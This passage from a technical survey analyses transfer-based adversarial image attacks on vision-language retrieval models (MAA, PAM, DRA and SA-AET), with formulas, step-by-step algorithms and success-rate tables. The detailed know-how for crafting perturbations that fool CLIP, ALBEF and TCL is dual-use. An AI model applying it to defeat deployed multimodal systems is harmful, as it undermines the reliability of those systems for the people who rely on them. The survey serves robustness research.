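
### ScMix in a per-image attack

The Meticulous Adversarial Attack (MAA) paper tests ScMix in an attack that makes a separate perturbation for each image. MAA enlarges the adversarial image, slides a crop window across it and computes gradients on the crops. It pushes the image away from its clean version at several layers of the encoder, and from its caption at the final layer. It also changes one word of the caption.

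Zhang and colleagues replaced the sliding crops with ScMix and, separately, with DIM, and kept the rest of the attack unchanged. They used 40 steps and a budget of 4/255. The table gives text-retrieval attack success at R@1 on Flickr30K, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the source model. The rows for the changed word and SGA come from their main comparison.

| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ResNet-101 | ALBEF | TCL |
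|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed word only | 24.79 | 30.27 | 9.18 | 9.59 |
| SGA, with changed word | 32.14 | 44.01 | 14.86 | 16.26 |
| MAA without augmentation | 25.47 | 38.83 | 12.62 | 13.91 |
| MAA with ScMix | 24.66 | 37.04 | 12.30 | 13.28 |
| MAA with DIM | 42.12 | 62.45 | 27.22 | 31.61 |
| Full MAA | 54.36 | 72.23 | 32.45 | 41.42 |

ScMix does slightly worse than no augmentation on all four targets. In image retrieval, the two are within half a point of each other. In text retrieval on ViT-L/14, MAA with ScMix does no better than changing the word alone.

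DIM beats ScMix by 15 to 25 points. SGA also beats the ScMix version on every target, in both retrieval directions, but that comparison is less controlled because SGA and MAA use different losses.

DIM produced a large gain in the MAA paper but added only about two points on CLIP when Lu and colleagues combined it with Co-Attack. Two other runs in the MAA paper suggest an explanation for the large gain. Enlarging the image without sliding the crop window gives 38.60% on ResNet-101, about the same as no augmentation. Sliding the window without enlarging the image gives 62.32%, almost the same as DIM. DIM's padding also moves the picture within the frame, so its gain may come more from changes in position than from changes in size.

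The MAA tables may contain copying errors. They give the same pair of source-model rates, 94.13% and 96.78%, for six combinations of attack and source model, which is too many to be a likely coincidence. None of those figures are in the comparison of augmentations, where the gap between ScMix and DIM is too large for ordinary run-to-run variation, but that comparison is a single experiment with one source model.

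The group that tested ScMix here also invented it, so its failure is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of the method. A more plausible reason is the difference between universal and per-image attacks. A universal perturbation has to work on every picture, so learning it on unfamiliar blends does little harm and may help. A per-image perturbation only has to work on one picture, but ScMix crops away parts of that picture and puts another photograph on top, so the gradient is computed on an image quite unlike the one the target model will receive.

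*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) also discusses CutMix and ScMix as ways of making a perturbation work across images, which is again closer to the aim of a universal attack than to changing one image for retrieval. The paper starts from CroPA, an attack that makes a perturbation for one image that works with many prompts.

If unfamiliar content is the problem, a per-image attack needs to blend in an image that shows the same scene and still fits the caption, such as the clean image.

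## Sampling between the clean, previous and current adversarial images

Blending the adversarial image with the clean one only makes the perturbation fainter, without adding content from other images. At each step, the DRA attack draws several such blends, each a weighted average of the clean image, the previous adversarial image and the current one, and computes its gradient at one of them.

Gao and colleagues, whose tests of SGA with and without resized copies appear above, introduced DRA. They call the set of possible averages the "intersection region" and don't name the method. In *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, a journal extension with the same two lead authors, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024) call the method DRA and the region an "evolution triangle".

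### A precursor that samples towards plain colours

The path-augmented method (PAM), an earlier attack on image classifiers, also takes gradients at points between images. Zhang, Huang and colleagues introduced it in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023). They are not the Zhang, Huang and Bai who wrote the ETU paper.

PAM starts from the observation that halving an image's colour values gives the same result as averaging it with an image of zeros, so SIM's copies lie on a straight line from the adversarial image to a single plain colour. That colour is black if values run from 0 to 255. PAM's experiments use values from −1 to 1, where zero is mid-grey, so the copies fade towards grey instead of darkening. Admix's copies lie on a similar line that starts from the blended image.

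Zhang and colleagues thought that one line gave too little variety and that its far end was too blank to say much about the picture. PAM uses several lines, each leading to a different colour. Setting red, green and blue to −1, 0 or 1 gives 27 candidate colours. Before the attack, Zhang and colleagues rank the 27 lines by how well attacks along each one transfer on a separate set of 1,000 images, and they keep the best eight. With v′ as the current adversarial image and c as the plain colour, the points on each line are

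x = (1/2ⁱ) · v′ + (1 − 1/2ⁱ) · c, for i = 0, 1, 2, 3

If a colour value is 0.4 in v′ and 1 in c, the four points have the values 0.4, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.925. The attack averages the gradients from all 32 points and takes one signed step.

PAM also trains a small network, the Semantics Predictor, to keep the object recognisable. For each line, it predicts a factor r between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight on c. The published formula leaves the image's own weight unchanged, so lowering r only moves the far end of the line from c towards mid-grey. Setting r to 0 gives SIM again.

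The next table gives success rates for images made on Inception-v3 with a budget of 16/255. All three attacks compute about the same number of gradients.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | 69.9 | 67.7 | 63.2 |
| Admix | 80.1 | 79.1 | 70.1 |
| PAM | 83.7 | 81.2 | 77.5 |

Nearly all of PAM's gain over SIM comes from the extra lines. Without the predictor, PAM still reaches 79.7% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 76.4% on ResNet-101. PAM also keeps its lead over Admix when both attacks add DIM's random resizing and a method that shifts the image. On Inception-v4, PAM then reaches 93.4% and Admix 88.1%.

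PAM never uses the clean image. Its lines start at the current adversarial image and lead away from the photograph. The photograph and the perturbation fade together along each line, and the photograph has a weight of only 1/8 at the furthest point. DRA weakens or alters the perturbation but leaves the photograph at full strength. Gao and colleagues list PAM among earlier augmentation methods and don't present DRA as an extension of it.

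### The evolution triangle

Write v for the clean image, v′ᵢ for the current adversarial image and v′ᵢ₋₁ for the previous one. Each sample is

e = β · v + γ · v′ᵢ₋₁ + η · v′ᵢ, with β + γ + η = 1

If no weight is negative, the possible samples fill a triangle with the three images at its corners. Giving one image all the weight returns that image.

If a colour value is 100 in the clean image, 104 in the previous adversarial image and 106 in the current one, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a sample value of 10 + 20.8 + 74.2 = 105. The same three weights apply to every value in the image, but their effect depends on how the attack has changed that value so far. The table compares two sets of weights, listed in the order clean, previous, current.

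| Clean | Previous | Current | Sample (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | Sample (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 106 | 105.0 | 104.4 |
| 100 | 108 | 108 | 107.2 | 107.2 |
| 100 | 101 | 99 | 99.5 | 100.1 |

The value in the second row has already reached the limit of an 8-level budget, and both samples reduce its change to 7.2 levels. The value in the third row has just crossed from above its clean value to below it, and one sample puts it below the clean value while the other puts it above. Sampling therefore changes the direction of the perturbation as well as its size.

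Writing δᵢ for the current perturbation and δᵢ₋₁ for the previous one makes this clearer:

e = v + γ · δᵢ₋₁ + η · δᵢ

The photograph v always has full weight, and only the perturbation varies. Unlike a mixed image, every sample therefore matches the caption as closely as the adversarial image does.

The same formula shows that no sample can exceed the perturbation budget ε. Both perturbations stay within ε, so no colour value in the sample differs from its clean value by more than

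γ · ε + η · ε = (1 − β) · ε

This is never more than ε. With a budget of 8 levels and a weight of 0.1 on the clean image, the limit is 7.2 levels, which the second row of the table reaches exactly.

The triangle is also very thin, because a single step moves a value by at most 2 levels, while the current image may be up to 8 levels from the clean one. A sample differs from the current image by at most 8β + 2γ levels at any position, or 1.2 levels when β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2. By comparison, mixing in the other photograph in the ScMix example changed a value by more than 18 levels.

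These small shifts may matter even though DRA later adds much larger random noise, the same noise that SGA uses. The noise has no consistent direction, so its effects on an embedding probably largely cancel. A shift within the triangle follows the perturbation, which fools the source model despite being smaller than the noise.

### One step of DRA

The triangle needs a previous adversarial image. DRA therefore starts from the clean image plus random noise and takes one ordinary SGA step. Each of the other nine steps then goes as follows, with t as the caption, α as the step size and g(e, s) as the sample e resized by a factor s:

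1. Draw five random samples e₁ to e₅ from the triangle.
2. Compute a trial step at each sample: pₖ = α · sign(∇J(eₖ, t)).
3. Add each trial step to the current image, and keep the sample eₘ whose step gives the highest loss: m = argmaxₖ J(v′ᵢ + pₖ, t).
4. Resize eₘ to SGA's five scales and add the random noise.
5. Add up the gradients from the resized copies and update the current image: v′ᵢ₊₁ = clip( v′ᵢ + α · sign( Σₛ ∇J(g(eₘ, s), t) ) ).

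Gao and colleagues omit the clipping from their update formula, but their stated budget requires it. Jia and colleagues include it when they write out SGA's update.

DRA computes the gradient at the sample but applies the step to the current image. In the example above, the sample has the value 105 and the current image has 106. If the summed gradient is positive, the step raises the current image's value from 106 to 108. SGA would resize the current image instead of the sample, and if the gradient there were negative, the value would fall to 104.

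DRA uses the trial steps only to choose a sample. It then discards all five and computes a new gradient on the resized copies of eₘ, which may move many pixels in a different direction from the winning trial step. DRA therefore applies random sampling first and resizing second, and it still includes the input diversity that SGA uses.

If the current image always has all the weight, every sample is identical to it and the image attack becomes SGA, which is why Gao and colleagues describe SGA as a special case of their method. A sample near the previous adversarial image gives roughly the gradient from one step earlier. This probably smooths the attack's path a little, as momentum does in other attacks by adding earlier gradients to the current one.

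### How the caption selects a sample

Gao and colleagues call the third step "text-guided" because the loss measures how far the image is from its caption. Suppose the current image's similarity to its caption is 0.20, and the five trial steps would lower it to 0.15, 0.12, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.16. DRA keeps the second sample because the lowest similarity, 0.12, gives the highest loss.

DRA evaluates the trial steps only on the source model. Of the five samples, it favors the one whose gradient does the most damage to that model, which may not be the one that transfers best. This may work against the purpose of sampling, which is to find gradients that depend less on the source model.

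The published results don't show whether selection helps, because Gao and colleagues report no run that draws a single sample or picks one of the five at random. The selection formula also doesn't clip the trial images, so a sample could be chosen partly for changes that clipping in the final update would undo.

### The matching change to the caption attack

SGA bases its final word change only on the finished adversarial image. Gao and colleagues argue that this ties the choice too closely to the source model, which produced that image. DRA instead moves the caption away from all three corners of the last triangle. With v′_T as the finished image and v′_T₋₁ as the one before it, the new caption is

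t′ = argmax [ 0.6 · J(v, t′) + 0.2 · J(v′_T, t′) + 0.2 · J(v′_T₋₁, t′) ]

SGA and DRA can choose different substitute words. Suppose one word gives the caption a similarity of 0.30 with the clean image, 0.05 with the finished image and 0.08 with the previous image, while another gives 0.22, 0.10 and 0.12. SGA picks the first word because it gives the lower similarity with the finished image. DRA picks the second because its weighted similarity is 0.176, compared with 0.206 for the first.

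Gao and colleagues justify the large weight on the clean image on the grounds that this image is independent of the source model. A simpler reason may be that, if the perturbation has little effect on a target model, that model probably gives the adversarial image almost the same embedding as the clean one. The best word is then the one that moves the caption away from the clean image.

Their test of the weights fits either explanation. They used ALBEF as the source model and tried several ways of dividing the remaining weight between the two adversarial images. The table gives the range of text-retrieval success rates at R@1 on Flickr30K.

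| Weight on clean image | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89.67–90.52 | 41.72–42.21 | 45.08–46.49 |
| 0.4 | 91.15–91.25 | 44.91–45.52 | 48.15–49.04 |
| 0.6 | 90.94–91.57 | 46.01–46.38 | 49.04–49.55 |
| 0.8 | 90.31–90.73 | 45.77–46.13 | 49.34–49.46 |

How the weight is split between the two adversarial images hardly matters. Raising the clean image's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 adds about four points on the transformer version of CLIP and slightly less on the convolutional one, but only about one point on TCL. This weight affects the caption and not the image perturbation, so some of DRA's gain on CLIP must come from choosing better words.

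### Transfer at the usual budget

Gao and colleagues compared SGA and DRA using ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives text-retrieval success at R@1 on Flickr30K for every pair of different models. Both attacks also change one word of the caption.

| Source → target | SGA | DRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 87.88 | 91.57 | 3.69 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, transformer | 36.69 | 46.26 | 9.57 |
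| ALBEF → CLIP, convolutional | 39.59 | 49.55 | 9.96 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 92.49 | 95.20 | 2.71 |
| TCL → CLIP, transformer | 36.81 | 47.24 | 10.43 |
| TCL → CLIP, convolutional | 41.89 | 52.23 | 10.34 |
| CLIP, transformer → ALBEF | 22.42 | 27.84 | 5.42 |
| CLIP, transformer → TCL | 25.08 | 27.82 | 2.74 |
| CLIP, transformer → CLIP, convolutional | 53.26 | 64.88 | 11.62 |
| CLIP, convolutional → ALBEF | 15.64 | 19.50 | 3.86 |
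| CLIP, convolutional → TCL | 18.02 | 21.60 | 3.58 |
| CLIP, convolutional → CLIP, transformer | 39.02 | 48.47 | 9.45 |

DRA does better than SGA in all twelve cases, by about seven points on average, and in all twelve image-retrieval comparisons, by about 7.5 points on average. Even the smallest of these gains is well above the run-to-run variation of about one point that Lu and colleagues reported for SGA. SGA already resizes the image, so DRA's advantage is in addition to any gain from input diversity.

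The gains are largest when the target is a version of CLIP. The new caption rule also helps most on these targets, so the image perturbation itself may not transfer best to them.

SGA leaves little room for improvement when ALBEF attacks TCL, so it helps to compare failures as well. Calculated from the image totals worked out earlier, failures on TCL fall from 115 with SGA to 80 with DRA, out of 949 images, a 30% reduction. On the transformer version of CLIP, they fall from 516 to 438 of 815, or by 15%. DRA therefore removes a larger share of the failures on TCL, although its success rate rises by more percentage points on CLIP.

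Attacks transferred from CLIP to the fused models still mostly fail. When transferred from CLIP's transformer to ALBEF, DRA succeeds on 267 of 959 images, compared with 215 for SGA. The gain is larger in image retrieval, where the success rate rises from 34.59% to 42.84%.

DRA's advantage on CLIP shrinks when success requires pushing every correct caption further down the list. When attacks are transferred from ALBEF to CLIP's transformer, DRA leads by 9.6 points at R@1, 5.0 at R@5 and 3.0 at R@10 (17.17% against 14.13%). Many of its additional successes at R@1 must therefore involve a correct caption that dropped only a few places. On TCL, DRA's lead is slightly larger at R@10 (4.5 points) than at R@1.

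DRA gives up almost nothing on the source model. With ALBEF as the source, both attacks succeed on 99.9% of text-retrieval queries at R@1.

### The pattern on MSCOCO

On MSCOCO, with the same settings, DRA again beats SGA for every pair of different models in text retrieval. The average gain is about 6.5 points, close to the Flickr30K figure, but the gains are distributed differently across pairs. They are smaller than on Flickr30K when ALBEF is the source model.

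| Source → target | SGA | DRA |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 87.46 | 88.81 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, transformer | 63.72 | 69.25 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, convolutional | 63.91 | 68.53 |
| CLIP, transformer → ALBEF | 43.75 | 52.69 |
| CLIP, transformer → TCL | 44.05 | 51.88 |

For attacks transferred from CLIP's transformer to ALBEF and TCL, the gains are 8.9 and 7.8 points, compared with 5.4 and 2.7 on Flickr30K. The weak transfer from CLIP to the fused models therefore depends partly on the dataset.

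Success rates on CLIP are higher for MSCOCO than for Flickr30K, partly because changing a word is more effective on MSCOCO. This isn't visible in the comparison at 8/255, where the MSCOCO figures for the caption-only attack are an exact copy of the Flickr30K ones. The comparison at 2/255 gives different MSCOCO figures, which should apply at any image budget because this attack doesn't change the image. With words chosen on ALBEF, the caption-only attack succeeds on 44.94% of queries to CLIP's transformer, rather than the copied 29.33%. DRA's 69.25% is about 24 points higher than 44.94%, and SGA's 63.72% is about 19 points higher.

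### A smaller budget

Gao and colleagues also tested a budget of 2/255, with ten steps of 0.5/255. They conclude that DRA still transfers much better than SGA, but this is true only for some pairs of models.

For adversarial examples made with ALBEF on Flickr30K, the attack success rate in text retrieval rises from 45.42% to 49.74% on TCL, from 33.38% to 39.14% on the transformer version of CLIP, and from 34.93% to 41.38% on the convolutional version. At this budget, the average gain across all twelve pairs of different models is 3.2 points, less than half the gain at 8/255. SA-Attack improved on SGA by about 2 points at the same budget as the 3.2-point gain.

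The exceptions are attacks from CLIP on the fused models. These are the text-retrieval rates at R@1.

| Source → target | Flickr30K, SGA | Flickr30K, DRA | MSCOCO, SGA | MSCOCO, DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer → ALBEF | 13.40 | 12.51 | 33.41 | 35.96 |
| CLIP, transformer → TCL | 16.23 | 14.65 | 37.54 | 36.32 |
| CLIP, convolutional → ALBEF | 11.42 | 12.20 | 31.61 | 33.26 |
| CLIP, convolutional → TCL | 14.91 | 14.33 | 34.81 | 33.89 |

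DRA does worse than SGA in five of the eight comparisons, including all four with TCL as the target. The differences are small, so DRA may not really be worse here, but it has no clear advantage either.

The size of the triangle may explain part of this. At 2/255, a sample with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on the clean and previous images differs from the current image by at most 0.3 levels, a quarter of the earlier limit, so the gradients at the five samples are probably much more alike. The results for transfer from ALBEF to TCL fit this explanation, since DRA removes 30% of SGA's failures at 8/255 but only 8% at 2/255, where they fall from 518 to 477. A weaker perturbation alone could also have produced this pattern, so a proper test would have to vary the size of the triangle while keeping the budget fixed.

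### The number of samples

Drawing more samples gives the attack more gradients to choose from, but it does not improve transfer. Gao and colleagues varied the number of samples from three to seven. They used ALBEF as the source model with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested on Flickr30K text retrieval.

| Samples per step | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
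| 3 | 90.62 | 45.64 | 48.83 |
| 4 | 91.36 | 45.83 | 50.45 |
| 5 | 91.57 | 46.26 | 49.55 |
| 6 | 90.94 | 45.79 | 50.70 |
| 7 | 89.88 | 45.40 | 50.70 |

Five samples give the best results on TCL and on CLIP's transformer, but the differences are small and don't follow a steady trend. Three samples do almost as well as five, and each extra sample makes the attack slower.

Gao and colleagues chose the number of samples and the caption weights using the same dataset and target models they used for their main Flickr30K comparison. This slightly favours DRA, since its main results come from the best settings they found. But the effect must be small, because every setting they tried beats SGA on all three targets, and DRA keeps its lead on MSCOCO with the settings chosen on Flickr30K.

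Sampling the triangle at random may be inefficient. If some parts of it give more transferable gradients than others, sampling only from those parts could help more than taking more samples from the whole triangle.

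## Which part of the triangle to sample from

DRA samples from anywhere in the triangle. Jia and colleagues divided the triangle into six parts and found that sampling from just one of them improves transfer. Their method, SA-AET ("semantic-aligned adversarial evolution triangle"), uses only that part. It also changes the loss by projecting the embeddings onto a subspace built from captions. They released the preprint in November 2024 and published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

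### Six sub-triangles

The three weights in a sample have six possible orders from largest to smallest, and each order defines a sub-triangle.

In this example, a colour value is 100 in the clean image, 104 in the previous adversarial image and 106 in the current one. The table shows the result of applying weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to these values in each order.

| Sub-triangle | Largest weight | Middle weight | Smallest weight | Sample value |
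|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | Previous | Current | 101.8 |
| B | Previous | Clean | Current | 103.0 |
| C | Previous | Current | Clean | 104.2 |
| D | Current | Previous | Clean | 104.8 |
| E | Current | Clean | Previous | 104.0 |
| F | Clean | Current | Previous | 102.2 |

The sum for sub-triangle A is 60 + 31.2 + 10.6 = 101.8. As in DRA, the attack still applies the step to the current image.

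With ALBEF as the source model, sampling from sub-triangle A gave better transfer than sampling from any of the other five parts or the whole triangle. Sub-triangle C gave the worst transfer. SGA corresponds to the corner that D and E share.

Jia and colleagues describe A as the part nearest to the clean image and second nearest to the previous adversarial image. In A, the clean image has the largest weight and the previous adversarial image the second largest, but the distances don't always follow that order because the two adversarial images are usually close together. For instance, weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 are also in A, but the example's value is then 102.9, which is closer to the previous adversarial image's 104 than to the clean image's 100.

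The sub-triangles differ mainly in how much they weaken the perturbation. If samples are spread evenly within each sub-triangle, the clean image has an average weight of 61% in A and F, 28% in B and E, and 11% in C and D, so the perturbation has roughly 39%, 72% and 89% of its full strength, respectively. The best sub-triangle to sample from is one of the two with the weakest perturbation, and the worst is one of the two with the strongest.

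Strength can't explain why A beats F or why C does worse than D, since the parts in each pair weaken the perturbation equally. They differ only in which adversarial image has more weight. A and C have more of the previous image, and F and D have more of the current one, so having more of the previous image isn't always better.

### The samples DRA chooses

DRA could already draw samples from sub-triangle A, but it seems to have rarely used them. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues report the average weights of the three images in the selected samples for each of the four source models on Flickr30K. The current adversarial image usually averages more than 60% of the weight and never more than 85%, the clean image about 5–15%, and the previous adversarial image about 5–25%. These averages fall in sub-triangles D and E, whereas every sample in A gives the clean image at least a third of the weight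 and the current image at most a third.

The likely reason is DRA's selection rule, which keeps the sample whose trial step does the most damage on the source model. For a small step p, the loss after the step is approximately

J(v′ + p) ≈ J(v′) + p · ∇J(v′)

The second term is largest when every entry of p has the same sign as the gradient at the current image v′. If that gradient has the entries +4, −1 and +2, a step with matching signs raises the loss by 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 times the step size. A step computed elsewhere in the triangle, with the wrong sign for the second entry, raises it by only 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 times the step size. The rule therefore favours samples whose gradients resemble the one at the current image, and these will tend to be close to that image.

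The current image's share falls as the attack proceeds. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation budget, saying that relying heavily on the current image becomes less effective once the accumulated changes exceed the limit and are clipped. But their selection formula doesn't clip the trial images, so clipping can't affect the comparison directly. The share may also fall because the approximation above gets worse as the source model's loss approaches its maximum, which would make the current image's gradient a less reliable guide.

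The selection rule may not be the only reason the selected samples lie near the current image. If DRA drew its five samples evenly from the triangle, always selecting the sample with the most weight on the current image would give that image an average weight of only 63%, and no rule could bring the clean image's average below 9%. The reported averages seem to go beyond both limits, so DRA probably draws more of its samples near the current image. Gao and colleagues say only that the sampling is random. Comparing the weights in all five samples with those in the selected one would show how much the rule contributes.

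The rule helps explain why DRA's samples look the way they do, but there is little evidence that it harms transfer much. Choosing from more samples should strengthen the rule's bias toward the current image, yet going from three samples to seven made little difference to DRA's results.

SA-AET keeps the same selection rule and changes only the region of the triangle it samples from. Everywhere in the new region, the clean image has the largest weight, and the samples are much further from the current image. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3 on the clean and previous images, a colour value can differ from the current one by up to 5.4 levels at the usual budget, compared with 1.2 levels for weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

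### A loss based on a caption subspace

SA-AET's second change concerns the embeddings. An image embedding may record things that captions rarely mention, such as lighting or texture. Jia and colleagues argue that this extra information can dominate the similarity between image and caption, so that the perturbation depends too much on the source model. They try to remove it in three steps:

1. Encode N captions with the source model's text encoder and collect the embeddings in a matrix. Each embedding contains d numbers.
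2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that together span the same space as the caption embeddings. Write U for the matrix with these directions as its columns.
3. Compute the projection matrix P = UUᵀ, and multiply both the image embedding and the caption embedding by P before comparing them.

The published loss is

J = (F_I(v′)P) · (F_T(t)P) / d

As printed, this loss grows as the image and caption become more similar, so an attack that maximises it would help the model. The implementation must reverse the sign or minimise the loss.

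A bigger problem with the formula is that, with enough different captions, the projection removes nothing from the image's embedding, because it removes only what lies outside the subspace the captions span. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the image's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). A single caption at (1, 0) spans a line, and projecting the image onto that line gives (0.6, 0). Adding a second caption at (0.8, 0.6) makes the captions span the whole plane, so the projection returns (0.6, 0.8) unchanged.

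Jia and colleagues use 40% of the test captions, or about 2,000 for Flickr30K. ALBEF compares images and captions using 256-dimensional embeddings. Unless the captions are very repetitive, 2,000 of them will span all 256 dimensions, which makes P the identity matrix. The paper lists N perpendicular directions, but a 256-dimensional space can't contain 2,000 of them.

Using fewer captions wouldn't fully solve this, because the loss is a plain dot product. Any part of the image embedding that is perpendicular to the caption adds nothing to the dot product, so for any caption inside the subspace, the printed loss is the same with or without the projection. In the example with one caption, the dot product of (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is 0.6 both before and after projection.

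The same formula makes more sense in *ReCLIP* (2023), which Jia and colleagues cite. ReCLIP adapts CLIP to classify images without labelled examples, and builds its subspace from the class names. CIFAR10 has ten classes, so the names span at most ten directions and the projection removes most of the image embedding. ReCLIP also measures cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of the embeddings by their lengths. Projection raises the average similarity between images and their class names from 23% to 92.96%, mainly by shortening the image embeddings.

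*ReCLIP* then drops the first direction, which most class names share. This reduces the average similarity between different class names from 82% to 0.05%, while images keep a similarity of 90.19% to their own class names.

Dropping a shared direction could also help an attack. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its correct caption and 0.25 to a wrong one. Moving the image away from something both captions share might lower these to 0.20 and 0.15, but the correct caption would still rank first. Without the shared direction, the loss would reward only changes related to the differences between the captions.

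The SA-AET preprint does not specify any direction to drop, and the journal version's abstract says only that the subspace reduces redundancy in the image features. The measured gains below suggest that the implementation does more than the printed formula, such as dropping directions or rescaling the projected embeddings. A reimplementation based only on the formula might not reproduce those gains.

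### How many captions the projection needs

Jia and colleagues added the projection to DRA and varied the share of test captions from 10% to 100%, using ALBEF as the source model and Flickr30K as the dataset. The table gives text-retrieval success at R@1 for some of the settings.

| Share of test captions | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection (DRA) | 91.57 | 46.26 | 49.55 |
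| 10% | 94.73 | 47.73 | 53.38 |
| 20% | 94.52 | 47.12 | 53.26 |
| 40% | 94.84 | 49.08 | 53.51 |
| 80% | 95.15 | 47.85 | 50.45 |
| 100% | 94.94 | 48.71 | 52.62 |

All ten settings beat DRA on every target in both retrieval directions, so the projection probably helps. The number of captions has no clear effect. Averaged over the three targets and both directions, using 10% of the captions gives 68.5% and using 40% gives 68.6%, compared with 65.7% for DRA. This would make sense if 500 captions already span nearly the same space as 5,000.

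The captions come from the test set, so the attack uses information about the data it is evaluated on. An attacker would normally know the captions of the images under attack, but not those of the other test images. The advantage is probably small, because a tenth of the captions works about as well as all of them. Using captions from the training set would have avoided this problem and tested whether the subspace works on new data.

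### Separating sampling from projection

The 40% setting lets us divide SA-AET's gain over DRA into two parts. The middle column below adds the projection to DRA's whole-triangle sampling, and the last column also restricts the samples to sub-triangle A. The figures are again for ALBEF on Flickr30K, at R@1.

| Target and task | DRA | DRA with projection | SA-AET |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCL, text retrieval | 91.57 | 94.84 | 96.42 |
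| CLIP transformer, text retrieval | 46.26 | 49.08 | 55.58 |
| CLIP convolutional, text retrieval | 49.55 | 53.51 | 57.22 |
| TCL, image retrieval | 91.17 | 94.10 | 96.02 |
| CLIP transformer, image retrieval | 56.80 | 58.47 | 63.89 |
| CLIP convolutional, image retrieval | 59.01 | 61.51 | 65.59 |

On CLIP's transformer, the projection adds 2.8 points in text retrieval and the change of sampling region adds another 6.5. This split probably overstates the projection's contribution, because 40% happened to be the best of the ten settings for this target. The average over all ten is 47.9%, which would reduce the projection's contribution to 1.7 points and raise that of the sampling region to 7.7.

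On TCL, the projection reduces the failures in the earlier image totals from 80 to 49, and the new sampling region reduces them further to 34. So the projection matters more than the choice of region when the target has the same architecture as the source. The reverse is true for CLIP's transformer, and on the convolutional CLIP the two contribute about equally in text retrieval.

This split depends on which of the two changes comes first. Jia and colleagues don't give matching figures for sub-triangle A with the original loss, so we can't tell from the table whether the two changes strengthen each other.

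### Results for all the source models

Jia and colleagues chose sub-triangle A by testing transfer from ALBEF, so results from the other source models help check whether the choice is specific to ALBEF. The table gives text-retrieval success at R@1 for every pair of different models, at the usual settings.

| Source → target | Flickr30K, DRA | Flickr30K, SA-AET | MSCOCO, DRA | MSCOCO, SA-AET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
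| ALBEF → TCL | 91.57 | 96.42 | 88.81 | 97.28 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, transformer | 46.26 | 55.58 | 69.25 | 76.57 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, convolutional | 49.55 | 57.22 | 68.53 | 76.17 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 95.20 | 98.85 | 94.72 | 97.78 |
| TCL → CLIP, transformer | 47.24 | 56.20 | 70.51 | 76.12 |
| TCL → CLIP, convolutional | 52.23 | 59.77 | 70.29 | 75.89 |
| CLIP, transformer → ALBEF | 27.84 | 36.60 | 52.69 | 57.64 |
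| CLIP, transformer → TCL | 27.82 | 39.20 | 51.88 | 57.30 |
| CLIP, transformer → CLIP, convolutional | 64.88 | 71.01 | 80.18 | 83.98 |
| CLIP, convolutional → ALBEF | 19.50 | 23.98 | 41.40 | 43.62 |
| CLIP, convolutional → TCL | 21.60 | 27.29 | 43.62 | 47.01 |
| CLIP, convolutional → CLIP, transformer | 48.47 | 54.11 | 70.43 | 73.67 |

SA-AET does better than DRA in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 7.0 points on Flickr30K and 5.1 on MSCOCO. On Flickr30K, its lead over DRA is about as large as DRA's lead over SGA. It also does better in every image-retrieval comparison between different models.

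SA-AET's largest gain over DRA on Flickr30K is 11.4 points, for attacks transferred from CLIP's transformer to TCL. DRA had improved on SGA by only 2.7 points there. The convolutional CLIP remains the weakest source for attacks on the fused models, and about three quarters of those attacks still fail on Flickr30K.

Some of the baseline figures for MSCOCO are wrong. The Co-Attack results from TCL are an exact copy of the Flickr30K ones, and two other Co-Attack rows seem to have their columns swapped. However, the same table corrects the caption-only results that the DRA paper copied from Flickr30K. The DRA and SA-AET rows show no similar errors.

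Tuning can't explain SA-AET's lead either. Jia and colleagues tried 14 ways of weighting the three images when choosing the caption's new word, on the dataset and targets from the main Flickr30K comparison. When attacks are transferred from ALBEF to CLIP's transformer, the worst setting succeeds on 51.53% of queries, 5.3 points above DRA. The best weights were close to DRA's, which they kept.

Two rows in the tuning results describe the same final settings, so comparing them gives a rough idea of random variation. Their success rates differ by at most 0.2 points on any target, far less than the gains over DRA.

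### What the ablation tests

Jia and colleagues also removed SA-AET's components one at a time. One version dropped the triangle from the image attack, another dropped it from the caption attack, and a third used the original loss without the projection. They made adversarial examples on ALBEF and on CLIP's transformer and tested each set on the other three models. Every reduced version transferred less well than the full method in all six cases.

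This supports keeping all three components, but it doesn't isolate the choice of sub-triangle, because removing the triangle from the image attack removes both the sampling and the restriction to sub-triangle A. The evidence for A comes from comparing the six parts of the triangle and from the gap between DRA with the projection and the full method.

The ablation also keeps the rule of choosing the most damaging sample. Varying the number of samples within A tests this rule indirectly, since with more samples there are more to choose from. For attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP's transformer, the success rate is 54.56% with three samples, 55.58% with five, 54.23% with six and 55.58% with seven. The choice of sample therefore seems to matter little once all the samples come from A. A single random sample from A might do almost as well without the trial steps, but Jia and colleagues don't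 report testing this.

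## Shuffling and transforming local regions

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 shuffle, bend or crop the adversarial image's own content and compute the gradient on the result. By contrast, sampling the evolution triangle varies only the perturbation, and image mixing adds content from other photographs.

### What a caption loses in a shuffle or a blend

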